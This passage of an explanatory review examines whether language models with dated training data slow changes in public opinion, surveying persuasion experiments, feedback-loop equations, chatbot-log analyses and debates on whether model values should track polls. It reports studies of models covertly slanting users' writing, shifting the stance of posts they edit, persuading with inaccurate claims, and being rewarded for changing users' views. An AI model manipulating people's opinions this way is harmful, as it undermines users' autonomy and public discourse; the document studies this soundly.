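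Neither paper includes several competing chatbots. In the feedback equations, competition would help. If four chatbots each learned from 25 of the 100 people, the condition for each would be 25 × x × y > 1, and the weights would have to exceed 0.2 instead of 0.1. Competition would help less if the companies trained on one another's output or on the same web pages. Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to studying several systems, finding that local ones, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in every setting they consider. Replacing these with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the local systems cover different topics, whereas commercial chatbots compete to answer the same questions.

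The feedback equations also have no conversations between people, who hear only from the chatbot. It would be natural to expect friends and colleagues to loosen a chatbot's hold, but adding them to the equations does the reverse. If each person gives other people's beliefs a total weight of z, lock-in requires only

(N − 1) × x × y + z > 1

With 100 people and weights of 0.09, the first term is 0.81 and the group is safe. A total weight of 0.2 on friends would push it over the threshold, because people also double-count their friends' evidence. The lag equations include friends' influence, but Tomašev and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the average path if everyone faces the same environment and influence runs equally in both directions. When a few people have far more influence than the rest, an outdated assistant can do disproportionate harm by slowing changes in those people's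 opinions.

Language models can also take part in conversations between people. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, describe a social network in which AI edits or explains people's posts. They found that several language models shifted the stance of posts on contested topics, even when instructed to preserve their meaning. In their mathematical model, people balance their original opinion against what others appear to think, and the AI moves every message slightly towards its own neutral point, so it acts like an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone hears and whose opinion never changes.

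An AI's small edits to people's posts can add up to a larger shift in opinion. Suppose everyone starts at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives their original opinion a weight of 0.2 and other people's posts a weight of 0.8. The AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.5, which at first is a change of only 0.02. People then adjust their opinions to the edited posts, and the AI edits what they write next. The average opinion eventually settles at about 0.64, a shift nearly three times the size of the first edit. If the AI's neutral point reflected the attitudes of its training cutoff, its edits would pull people's opinions towards those attitudes, even if no one asked the AI for an opinion.

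All of these equations assume a fixed population. In reality, new adults replace older ones, and a personal assistant has no old estimate of a new user, so generational change would gradually reduce the lag that Tomašev and colleagues describe. It would do much less to reduce the lag caused by a frozen model that everyone shares, because each new user would start with the same old answers.

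## Is there evidence that language models are holding opinion in place?

There is no direct evidence that language models are holding public opinion in place. Experiments clearly show that a model can change what people think. But there is little evidence that models move many people in the same direction, and seemingly none that an old model shifts its users towards old attitudes.

| What would have to be true | Evidence | Main gap |
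|---|---|---|
| Models change people's views | Strong | Researchers usually told the model to take a side |
| The change lasts | Moderate | Most of it fades, and long-term use is untested |
| Many people move the same way | Weak | The best study measured topics, not opinions |
| AI-written text shapes later models | Partial | The effect of AI-written web pages on attitudes is unmeasured |
| Old models pull people towards older views | None | No comparison of older and newer models |

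The return of AI-written text to later models matters only for the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe.

### Can a model change what people think?

A model can influence people who only want help with writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the team had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word.

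In a survey straight afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant had a slightly smaller effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help from the model, so they hadn't simply accepted its suggestions. Few noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 30 per cent of those who probably disagreed with the assistant and 10 per cent of those who probably agreed with it.

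Dated attitudes could spread in the same way, because a user who doesn't notice a slant has no reason to resist it. But Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong, and 86 per cent of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side. A model that is only a few years old would usually lean much less. The researchers also chose a topic, social media, on which few people have entrenched views. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier work in which opinionated assistants changed minds on a range of social issues, so the effect probably isn't limited to social media.

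Conversation can have a larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something non-political.

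| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The team paid the debaters, who included four world champions, to research the issues beforehand. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, but they did not improve significantly.

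The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team limited it to human typing speed and message length, the number fell to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar finding from experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

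Accuracy mattered much less than quantity. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people seemed largely unable to tell them apart. This is worrying for outdated models, because a figure that was right two years ago could probably persuade as well as a current one. However, the team had instructed the models to persuade people. A chatbot that mentions an old poll while helping with homework isn't making a sustained case for anything, so its effect could be far smaller.

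### How long does the influence last?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that talking to a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second, about 20 per cent of initial belief in both cases. The team followed up with the first study's participants after ten days and two months, and the effect had not changed significantly at either point.

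Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied this study's screening rules for participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190. They still report a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

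Changes in political attitudes are less durable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model for about nine minutes, and 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on their attitudes remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

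The difference between conspiracy theories and politics may arise because someone who finds out that their evidence for a conspiracy was wrong keeps that knowledge, whereas news, friends and party loyalty go on influencing people's views on policy. Kiley and Vaisey's finding that few people change their minds for good fits this explanation, although none of these experiments tested it.

A fading effect could still matter if conversations keep renewing it. Suppose each conversation moves someone by one point, 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later, and the person has one such conversation a month. If the effects simply add up, the person's shift would settle at

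1 / (1 − 0.4) = about 1.7 points

just after each conversation, falling to 0.7 just before the next. Repeated use would therefore keep the person slightly off course but wouldn't move them further and further away, and most of the effect would disappear within months of stopping. Real conversations might reinforce one another more than this, or become less effective as the user hears the same arguments again. The experiments can't settle this, because none of them followed people through months of ordinary use.

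There are good reasons to expect smaller effects outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that single political messages often have modest effects, that people have limited attention, and that few would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy unless paid. They also argue that exposure to digital content varies much more than its persuasiveness, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a weak influence could reach a large part of the public.

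### Are many people moving the same way?

If models moved some people to the left and others to the right, average opinion might barely change. A general slowdown in opinion change requires a common direction, and there are some signs that models could push people in one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes conflicting results on whether tailoring an argument to each person makes it more persuasive, and the large experiments by Hackenburg's team in 2025 found only small gains from tailoring. The same arguments can therefore influence very different people.

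People can also choose between models, but this may give them less variety than they expect. *IssueBench* (2025) uses 2.49 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues to measure which positions models take. On 20 of those issues, all the models tested were closer to the same side of American opinion. Someone who switched chatbots because of an answer on one of those issues could well get a similar answer from the next one. Models may differ more on the other issues, and newer models may differ more than those tested, which date from early 2025 or before.

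The best evidence from real use is Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations also used in the retuning experiments. It contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded over a year. The team examined whether the ideas in users' messages became less varied over time. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then grouped similar concepts into clusters and those clusters into larger ones. For the main analysis they kept the 2.5 per cent most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

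To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster containing both. Let T be the total number of concepts and S the number in that cluster. Then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T

The result is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. With 10,000 concepts, if every pair fell within a cluster of 100, T/S would be 100 and diversity would be 0.5.

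The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but doubt that this fully explains the difference. The opposite trends give little support to the idea that chatbots make everyone's concerns more alike.

The team also looked for a change in trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. They used a method called a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend line bends at a particular date. In its simplest form,

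diversity = a + b × time + c × (time since the switch, or 0 before it)

Here b is the slope before the switch and b + c is the slope after it, so a negative c means that diversity started to fall faster or rise more slowly. The team fitted curves instead of straight lines, but the principle is the same. Most other influences, such as a gradual shift in who uses chatbots, change smoothly and wouldn't produce a sudden change in slope.

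On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which the team had data. Other measures showed the same at two of the switches but gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 update. The method also can't rule out that something else changed at about the same time. For instance, a new version might attract different users or encourage existing users to try different tasks.

To deal with some of these problems, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users and estimated how each person's diversity changed after a switch, controlling for the user's identity, language, time and several other factors. The estimated change was negative on all six measures of diversity, but statistically significant on only two, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. Neither would pass a strict correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0083. The main measure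 had a p-value of 0.07 and drew on only 181 people. Because the six measures overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Diversity of concepts is a rough measure of diversity of opinion, since two people who both ask about abortion may disagree completely, and a user who stops asking about religion may still hold the same beliefs. Even if the drops are real, a new version might have narrowed people's questions by answering differently, without learning anything from its users.

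Research on writing suggests that AI could also make opinions look more alike than they are. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier research that associates writing suggestions with shorter, more predictable texts and more stock phrases. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models can shift the stance of the posts they edit. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore examines how readers perceive a writer who used AI, instead of only comparing the texts. If readers misjudged what other people think, they could adjust to a consensus that doesn't exist. This could slow change without altering any writer's private opinion, but researchers would have to measure readers' own attitudes over time to establish it.

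Researchers have long debated whether social media recommendation systems trap people among opinions like their own. Many studies found that they do, others found that they don't, and Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion. Since more than a decade of work hasn't settled the question for social media, a year of chatbot logs is unlikely to settle whether language models hold opinion in place.

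### Does AI-written text shape later models?

AI-written text is now common enough on the web to reach later models in large amounts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that, among more than 5 million web pages, the share containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25 per cent by August 2026. The estimate combines several detection tools and corrects for the AI text they miss and the human writing they wrongly flag.

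The figure depends on what is counted. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, which found AI content in 74 per cent of 900,000 new pages. That figure is for new pages only, and in both studies a page can count even if people wrote most of it, so the AI-written share of all new text could be much lower than either figure.

A developer's choice of pages also affects how much AI text a model learns from. AI text is most common on English-language pages and on pages that few others link to, and much rarer on government and university sites, so a developer that favours well-connected sites would collect less of it. Some of Li and colleagues' experiments used half new text and half replayed older text. If a monthly update had the same mix and a quarter of its new text were AI-written, about an eighth of the update would be AI-written, ignoring any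 AI text in the replayed half.

AI text also makes the date of a page a less reliable guide to the attitudes in it. If someone publishes an article in 2026 written by a model whose training text stops in 2023, a crawler will record it as new. A developer who adds the latest crawl to update a model could therefore be adding some of an older model's attitudes.

Bhatia and colleagues' experiments offer the clearest evidence that one model's positions can pass to another. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers in WildChat made a small Llama model far more neutral about immigration. But they trained it directly to imitate those answers. Similar sentences scattered among billions of words of web text might change a model much less. Studies of "model collapse", in which models get worse after training on text from other models, don't show how large this effect would be, because they concern the quality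 of the output and not its attitudes.

Establishing the full feedback loop would take even more evidence. Researchers would need to show that a model changed people's opinions, that those people then expressed the changed opinions in text or ratings, and that a later model learned them. The WildChat analysis links the release of new versions to users' messages, but it can't show that those versions learned from users whom an earlier version had influenced.

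### Do old models pull people towards older views?

None of these experiments tests whether an old model moves people towards the attitudes in its training text. The WildChat drops followed the arrival of newer versions, so they can't show the effect of keeping an old one. If an outdated model were keeping its users' opinions from changing, replacing it with a more current one should have let them change.

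Yakura and colleagues came closer by having people chat with Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1930, but they studied how people picture the past. They did not record whether anyone became more doubtful about married women taking paid jobs, which is the kind of change that would matter here.

Models can also persuade people in either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it, and later corrections reversed the rise. In the 2024 study, the model weakened beliefs even among people who said a theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

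AI could also speed up newer changes. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports similar experiments with 1,514 American adults, on conspiracy theories about two very recent attacks on political figures. According to the article, the chatbot could counter the theories while they were still emerging. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer opponents. Movements trying to change an attitude could use such AI as easily as those trying to preserve the attitude, though the companies that control the models could limit which positions the models argue for.

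Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to an older or a newer model for several months of ordinary use, then asking both groups about attitudes that had changed between the models' training cutoffs. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such experiments, but suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. The two models should differ only in the age of their training text, because a newer release is usually also better at arguing and may have a different manner.

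The test would need a lot of people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of people giving an answer and d is the difference the researchers want a good chance of detecting. Suppose an old model draws its users a tenth of the way towards its own estimate of public opinion. On immigration, a model that still reflected opinion in June 2024 would be 25 points out of date a year later, when p was 30 per cent. It would move users by 2.5 points, and the test would need about 5,400 people in each group. On same-sex marriage, a model that reflected the 71 per cent support of 2022 would be only 6 points out of date in 2026. The effect would be 0.6 points, and each group would need about 101,000 people.

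On marriage, the old model would also pull people towards more acceptance than the public now shows, so a researcher who looked only for a conservative drift would miss this effect.

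## Should a model's values follow public opinion?

A model should follow public opinion when a user asks what people think, or when the right answer depends on how people would react today. But a poll alone is a poor reason for a model to change its judgment of what is right, because majorities have been wrong, opinion can reverse within a year, and models may have helped shape it. Researchers disagree about what should guide those judgments instead.

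### Speaking for the present public

Many researchers who measure models against surveys assume that newer opinions are the better target. Liu and colleagues, for example, suppose without argument that it is desirable for models to reflect contemporary opinion. In *Adaptive Alignment*, a talk to a machine-learning conference, Kreuter argues that developers should keep feeding new evidence about norms into their systems because norms keep changing, and that survey archives going back decades could serve as benchmarks. Kreuter also warns that opinion research has long suffered from framing effects and unrepresentative samples, problems that developers would inherit.

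The best argument for following present public opinion is that millions of people use models whose makers they didn't choose, and they should have a say in the positions those models take. If the positions have to come from some public, today's has a better claim than the public of five years ago, some of whose members have since changed their minds or died. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) calls it a "democratic lag" when models reflect past majorities instead of present ones.

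Courts often have to decide what a "reasonable person" would think or do, and judges mostly rely on their own intuition. Arbel, a law professor, used eight language models to repeat three published experiments on ordinary people's judgments, collecting about 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced the main patterns, though they often exaggerated or understated the size of the effects. A judge could therefore use one as a rough check on lay opinion, but a model trained before the pandemic or the #MeToo movement might reflect views the public no longer holds.

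How much public opinion matters in law depends on the question. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer depends on what consumers are like now, so a model should answer based on today's consumers. Constitutional rights often protect people against the majority, so courts would defeat the purpose of those rights by following public opinion. Negligence involves both kinds of question, because a court asks what a careful person would do and what they should do. In a 1932 ruling, Judge Learned Hand accepted that prudence usually matches common practice, but added that common practice is, strictly, "never its measure".

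A similar distinction applies to everyday questions. Whether a word is rude depends largely on how people hear it now, so a model that gives an outdated answer is wrong. Stańczak and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests an evening in a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol, which is bad advice whether or not drinking is immoral.

Arbel suggests labelling a model with its training cutoff so that users can allow for later changes, and not using models on subjects where attitudes are changing quickly. Both ideas are sensible but limited. A label shows how old the newest text is, but not how opinion has changed since. Someone who read "June 2024" beside an estimate of how many Americans wanted less immigration could not tell from the label that the figure nearly halved within a year. The second suggestion is hard to follow because people often recognise that attitudes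 are changing quickly only after they have changed.

Even an outdated model may be more current than the alternative. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was about 25 years old.

A developer who accepts the argument must also decide which public to follow. For comparisons across countries, Liu and colleagues propose the average of all countries' answers as the ideal target, since no model can match every country at once. But that average can be far from opinion in a particular country, and a user in Cairo has no obvious reason to prefer it to an out-of-date Egyptian average.

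### When the majority is wrong, or turns round

In many societies, most people with any political voice once accepted slavery. A model that followed public opinion in one of those societies would have defended slavery until the abolitionists had won. A model frozen with older values would have done no better, but that is no reason to trust current opinion, since a model can go wrong by following the public of any period.

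Immigration is a good test because public opinion on it moved a long way and then came back. A model that took the majority's side each June would have opposed cuts to immigration in 2020, supported them in 2024 and opposed them again in 2025. The main arguments, such as those about the effects on wages, public services and the migrants themselves, did not swing back and forth with opinion. A user who asked for advice in 2024 and again in 2025 could fairly question why the model's answer had changed.

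One reply is that people may have kept the same principles and responded to a change in arrivals. That change is a good reason for a model to revise its answer, but a model could take account of it without looking at a poll.

The other reply is that a model could follow opinion slowly. A model that averaged the latest two June polls would never have backed a cut, but in 2025 its figure would have been more than 12 points above the public's. Choosing how slowly to follow also requires judging how far to trust the current majority.

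### Whose values count when values change?

A gap between a model's values and public opinion can close because the developer updates the model or because the model influences people until they agree with it. Experiments show that models can change people's minds, although most of their effect on political views fades, so a developer who sees the gap shrink can't tell from polls alone why it did.

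*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) expresses this problem mathematically. It lets the reward function, the measure of how good an outcome is, depend on a person's values at the time, so the same event can receive two different scores:

R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation before the model acts, a is what the model does, s′ is the situation afterwards, and θ and θ′ are the person's values at two different times.

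A user might rate one-sided political answers 3 out of 10 today, but 8 out of 10 after months of reading them. If the developer trains on ratings as they arrive, the model scores better by changing the user's views. If the developer counts only the user's original values, training will also penalise changes of mind that the user had good reasons for. "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight plausible definitions of what a model should aim at. All of them may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

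Philosophers have also studied this problem in individuals. Tomašev and colleagues cite L. A. Paul, who wrote in 2014 about experiences that change what a person cares about, such as becoming a parent. They point out that an assistant that holds people to their current values could keep them from having such experiences.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), asks which values should guide a decision when the decision itself will change them. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child may now prefer to stay child-free, but would endorse the adoption later, as a parent. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post, describes facing this choice and suggests treating oneself as a collective of past, present and future selves. Each self's values get a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted total. Leaving out past selves for simplicity,

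value of an option = w × (value to present self) + (1 − w) × (value to future self)

Suppose someone's present self rates emigrating at 4 and staying at 6. The self who had emigrated would rate emigrating at 9, and the self who had stayed would rate staying at 6. With equal weights, emigrating scores 6.5 and staying scores 6. If the present self has three quarters of the weight, emigrating scores 5.25, below the 6 for staying. The method makes the disagreement between selves explicit, but the answer depends on weights that the person has to choose.

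The same idea helps compare ways of training a model. A frozen model gives all the weight to past public opinion, while a model that follows the latest poll gives all the weight to current opinion. The comparison with a single life is imperfect because the public of 2050 will include people not yet born, and nobody alive now can speak for them.

How people came to change their views also matters. One way to judge a nudge, a small push towards one choice, is to ask whether the person approves of it afterwards. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. The objection applies equally to models. If a widely used chatbot had moved opinion on some issue, a later poll showing that people were happy with its answers would be weak evidence that it had been right to give them.

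### Learning from nine centuries of change

Public opinion may be mistaken, so a model could try to learn how societies correct their mistakes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues call this "progress alignment" in *ProgressGym* (2024). They argue that models trained on today's judgments inherit today's moral blind spots and, if widely used, could entrench them. They propose learning from history how moral beliefs change, so that a model can anticipate the next change.

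To create a history to learn from, the team continued pretraining Llama 3 models on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, about 38 gigabytes in all. Each model stands in for the people of its century. A model's answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, loyalty, fairness and world views give 19 scores, which make up its value profile. Two profiles have the maximum similarity of 1 when their scores are in the same proportions.

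The team then set three tasks in which an AI system moves through the centuries, learning from each stand-in's preferences:

- In PG-Follow, the system has to match the values of the current century.
- In PG-Predict, it sees the same preferences but scores more for matching later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the stand-in also learns from the system's answers, and the score depends on how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries. A system that held people back would do badly.

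The scoring rule for the second and third tasks gives the most weight to the most recent century. For each century, it adds the best similarity to that century or any later one. With only three centuries, a system with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, from earliest to latest, would score 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9. A system with similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would score 2.7, because the 0.9 would be counted three times.

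The simplest method trains the system on the current century's preferences. The other methods first predict future preferences, either by extending a straight line through the last two centuries or a curve through the last three. If people preferred one answer in the seventeenth century and the opposite answer in the eighteenth, the straight line predicts the eighteenth-century preference will be three times as strong in the nineteenth. The table gives the scores when the team trained with DPO and started from the same initial model each century.

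| Method | PG-Follow (out of 8) | PG-Predict (out of 45) | PG-Coevolve (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences only | 6.91 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| Straight line | 6.78 | 31.0 | 36.5 |
| Curve | 6.62 | 29.8 | 39.0 |

Trying to predict the future did not help on PG-Predict, the task designed to reward it. The curve did best on PG-Coevolve, but training with a separate reward model on current preferences alone came close, at 38.6. Combining reward-model training with either form of prediction damaged the model so badly that the team couldn't finish PG-Coevolve, though on the other two tasks the combination improved on the poor results of reward-model training alone. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and they tested only the smaller models, with 8 billion parameters. They also report no score for a system that never updated, which might have scored well too, because the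 stand-ins for different centuries had very similar values on several groups of questions.

The historical models may not represent their centuries very well. About two thirds of their training text by length comes from a collection of legal documents, and nearly all the text is in English. The team used a modern language model to clean the documents and put them into modern English, which may have added modern ideas. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king was that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be God's appointee, which is how a modern encyclopedia would describe the belief. The team acknowledges that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical values.

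Deciding what counts as progress is harder than improving the data. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. But their scoring rule rewards a system for resembling later centuries, which implies that later values are better, or at least worth aiming for. Europe's slave trade was far larger in the eighteenth century than in the sixteenth, so a sixteenth-century system that predicted the next two centuries correctly would have become more accepting of slavery. The scoring also stops at the present, so a system with a perfect score on PG-Predict would have the blind spots of the twenty-first century, which the project set out to escape.

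Qiu and colleagues could test their methods only on past changes in values, because nobody has records of future ones. A method that learned how people came to reject slavery might still be useful after 2022. But the methods tested so far only extend existing preferences. Qiu and colleagues accept that these methods can't produce new moral concepts, which seem to have driven much of past moral progress, and suggest that AI systems might help with moral philosophy instead.

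### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its job rather than aim to satisfy people's preferences. For a general assistant, these are the standards of a good assistant. Raters' choices still matter, but only as evidence about those standards. When raters prefer the less harmful of two answers, they help the developer learn what harmlessness requires.

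Pharmacists answer to professional standards in roughly this way. They take customers' wishes seriously, but a poll in favour of selling antibiotics without a prescription would not change what a pharmacist ought to do tomorrow, whereas a rule change made after open debate would. A model that answered to standards as pharmacists do wouldn't need to change its conduct because public opinion on immigration had shifted, though it would need to report the shift.

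One objection to using standards instead of public opinion is that somebody has to set them, and at present that is mostly the developer. Another is that standards, like developers' written rules, need interpreting. An instruction to be respectful could have ruled out "queer" in a staff newsletter thirty years ago and might allow it now. Standards may last longer than opinions, but applying them takes current knowledge of how people live and talk.

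Engineers can also plan for change before they know its direction. In *Design for value change* (2018), Ibo van de Poel observes that designers who try to build good values into technology have paid little attention to how those values may change while people use it. The features he associates with coping with such change include adaptability, flexibility and robustness. For a language model, adaptability might mean looking up a recent survey, and flexibility might mean that the developer can revise a rule without retraining the whole model. A robust answer would stay acceptable whichever way the norm moves, such as an enrolment form with two lines for "parent or guardian".

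Some changes introduce values that nobody considered at first. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of social media, where fake news and polarisation made truth and harm prevention new criteria for deciding which messages to allow. Van de Poel worries that companies are now racing to release generative AI with hardly any time to think about values, let alone changes in them. Planning for change makes later corrections easier, but developers still have to decide which changes to accept.

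### One question in a model's third year

Suppose an American user in June 2026 asks about same-sex marriage, and the model has a mid-2023 cutoff and was released in spring 2024. In Gallup's polls, support for legal recognition has fallen from 71 to 65 per cent since the cutoff. The table shows how the model should answer under each position, depending on what the user asks.

| Position | "How many Americans support it?" | "Should the law recognise it?" |
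|---|---|---|
| Follow the present public | 65 per cent | Yes, for as long as most people agree |
| Don't simply follow | 65 per cent | Whatever the arguments support, however the poll changes |
| Learn the process of moral change | 65 per cent | Yes, if the long rise from 1996 shows the direction of progress; less clear if later opinion is always better |
| Answer to agreed standards | 65 per cent | Whatever a good assistant should say, which may be a fair account of the arguments |
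| Design for value change | 65 per cent, with the poll's date | Any of these, provided that the developer can easily revise it |

All five positions agree on the first question. People who think a model should keep up with public opinion and people who think polls can't settle moral questions can both want the model to retrieve the newest survey and give the figure with its date. Much of the case against frozen models concerns this kind of answer, as do most of the measurements.

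The positions differ on the second question, and following public opinion is less simple than it sounds. If a model's own verdicts matched the full spread of opinion, it would tell about 65 of every hundred users that the law should recognise these marriages and tell the other 35 the opposite. Hardly anybody would want advice given that way. If it took the majority's side, its answer would have been the same in 2023 and 2026, but would flip if support fell from 51 to 49 per cent, a change too small for a single poll to detect.

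A model that learned from how values change could interpret the fall in support in two conflicting ways. If support had kept rising at its 1996 to 2022 pace, it would have reached about 78 per cent by 2026, so a model that extended the trend would treat the fall as a temporary setback. A model that assumed later values were better would treat it as progress, if it lasted. Data on past opinion can't show which interpretation is right, because that depends on what makes one moral view better than another.

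A model could describe the arguments and leave the verdict to the user, but this would not be entirely neutral. In one of the experiments that Arbel repeated, people judged someone who had skipped a precaution far more harshly when they heard that 90 per cent of people took it than when they heard that 10 per cent did. Many people treat what is common as a sign of what is right, so a model that reported only majority views could strengthen them. Giving the reasons on each side along with the figures would probably help, though a developer would still have to decide which views to include.

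A model also can't leave a value judgment to the user when nobody has asked for one. It can use neutral wording in an enrolment form, but in a story about a surgeon it often has to choose a pronoun.
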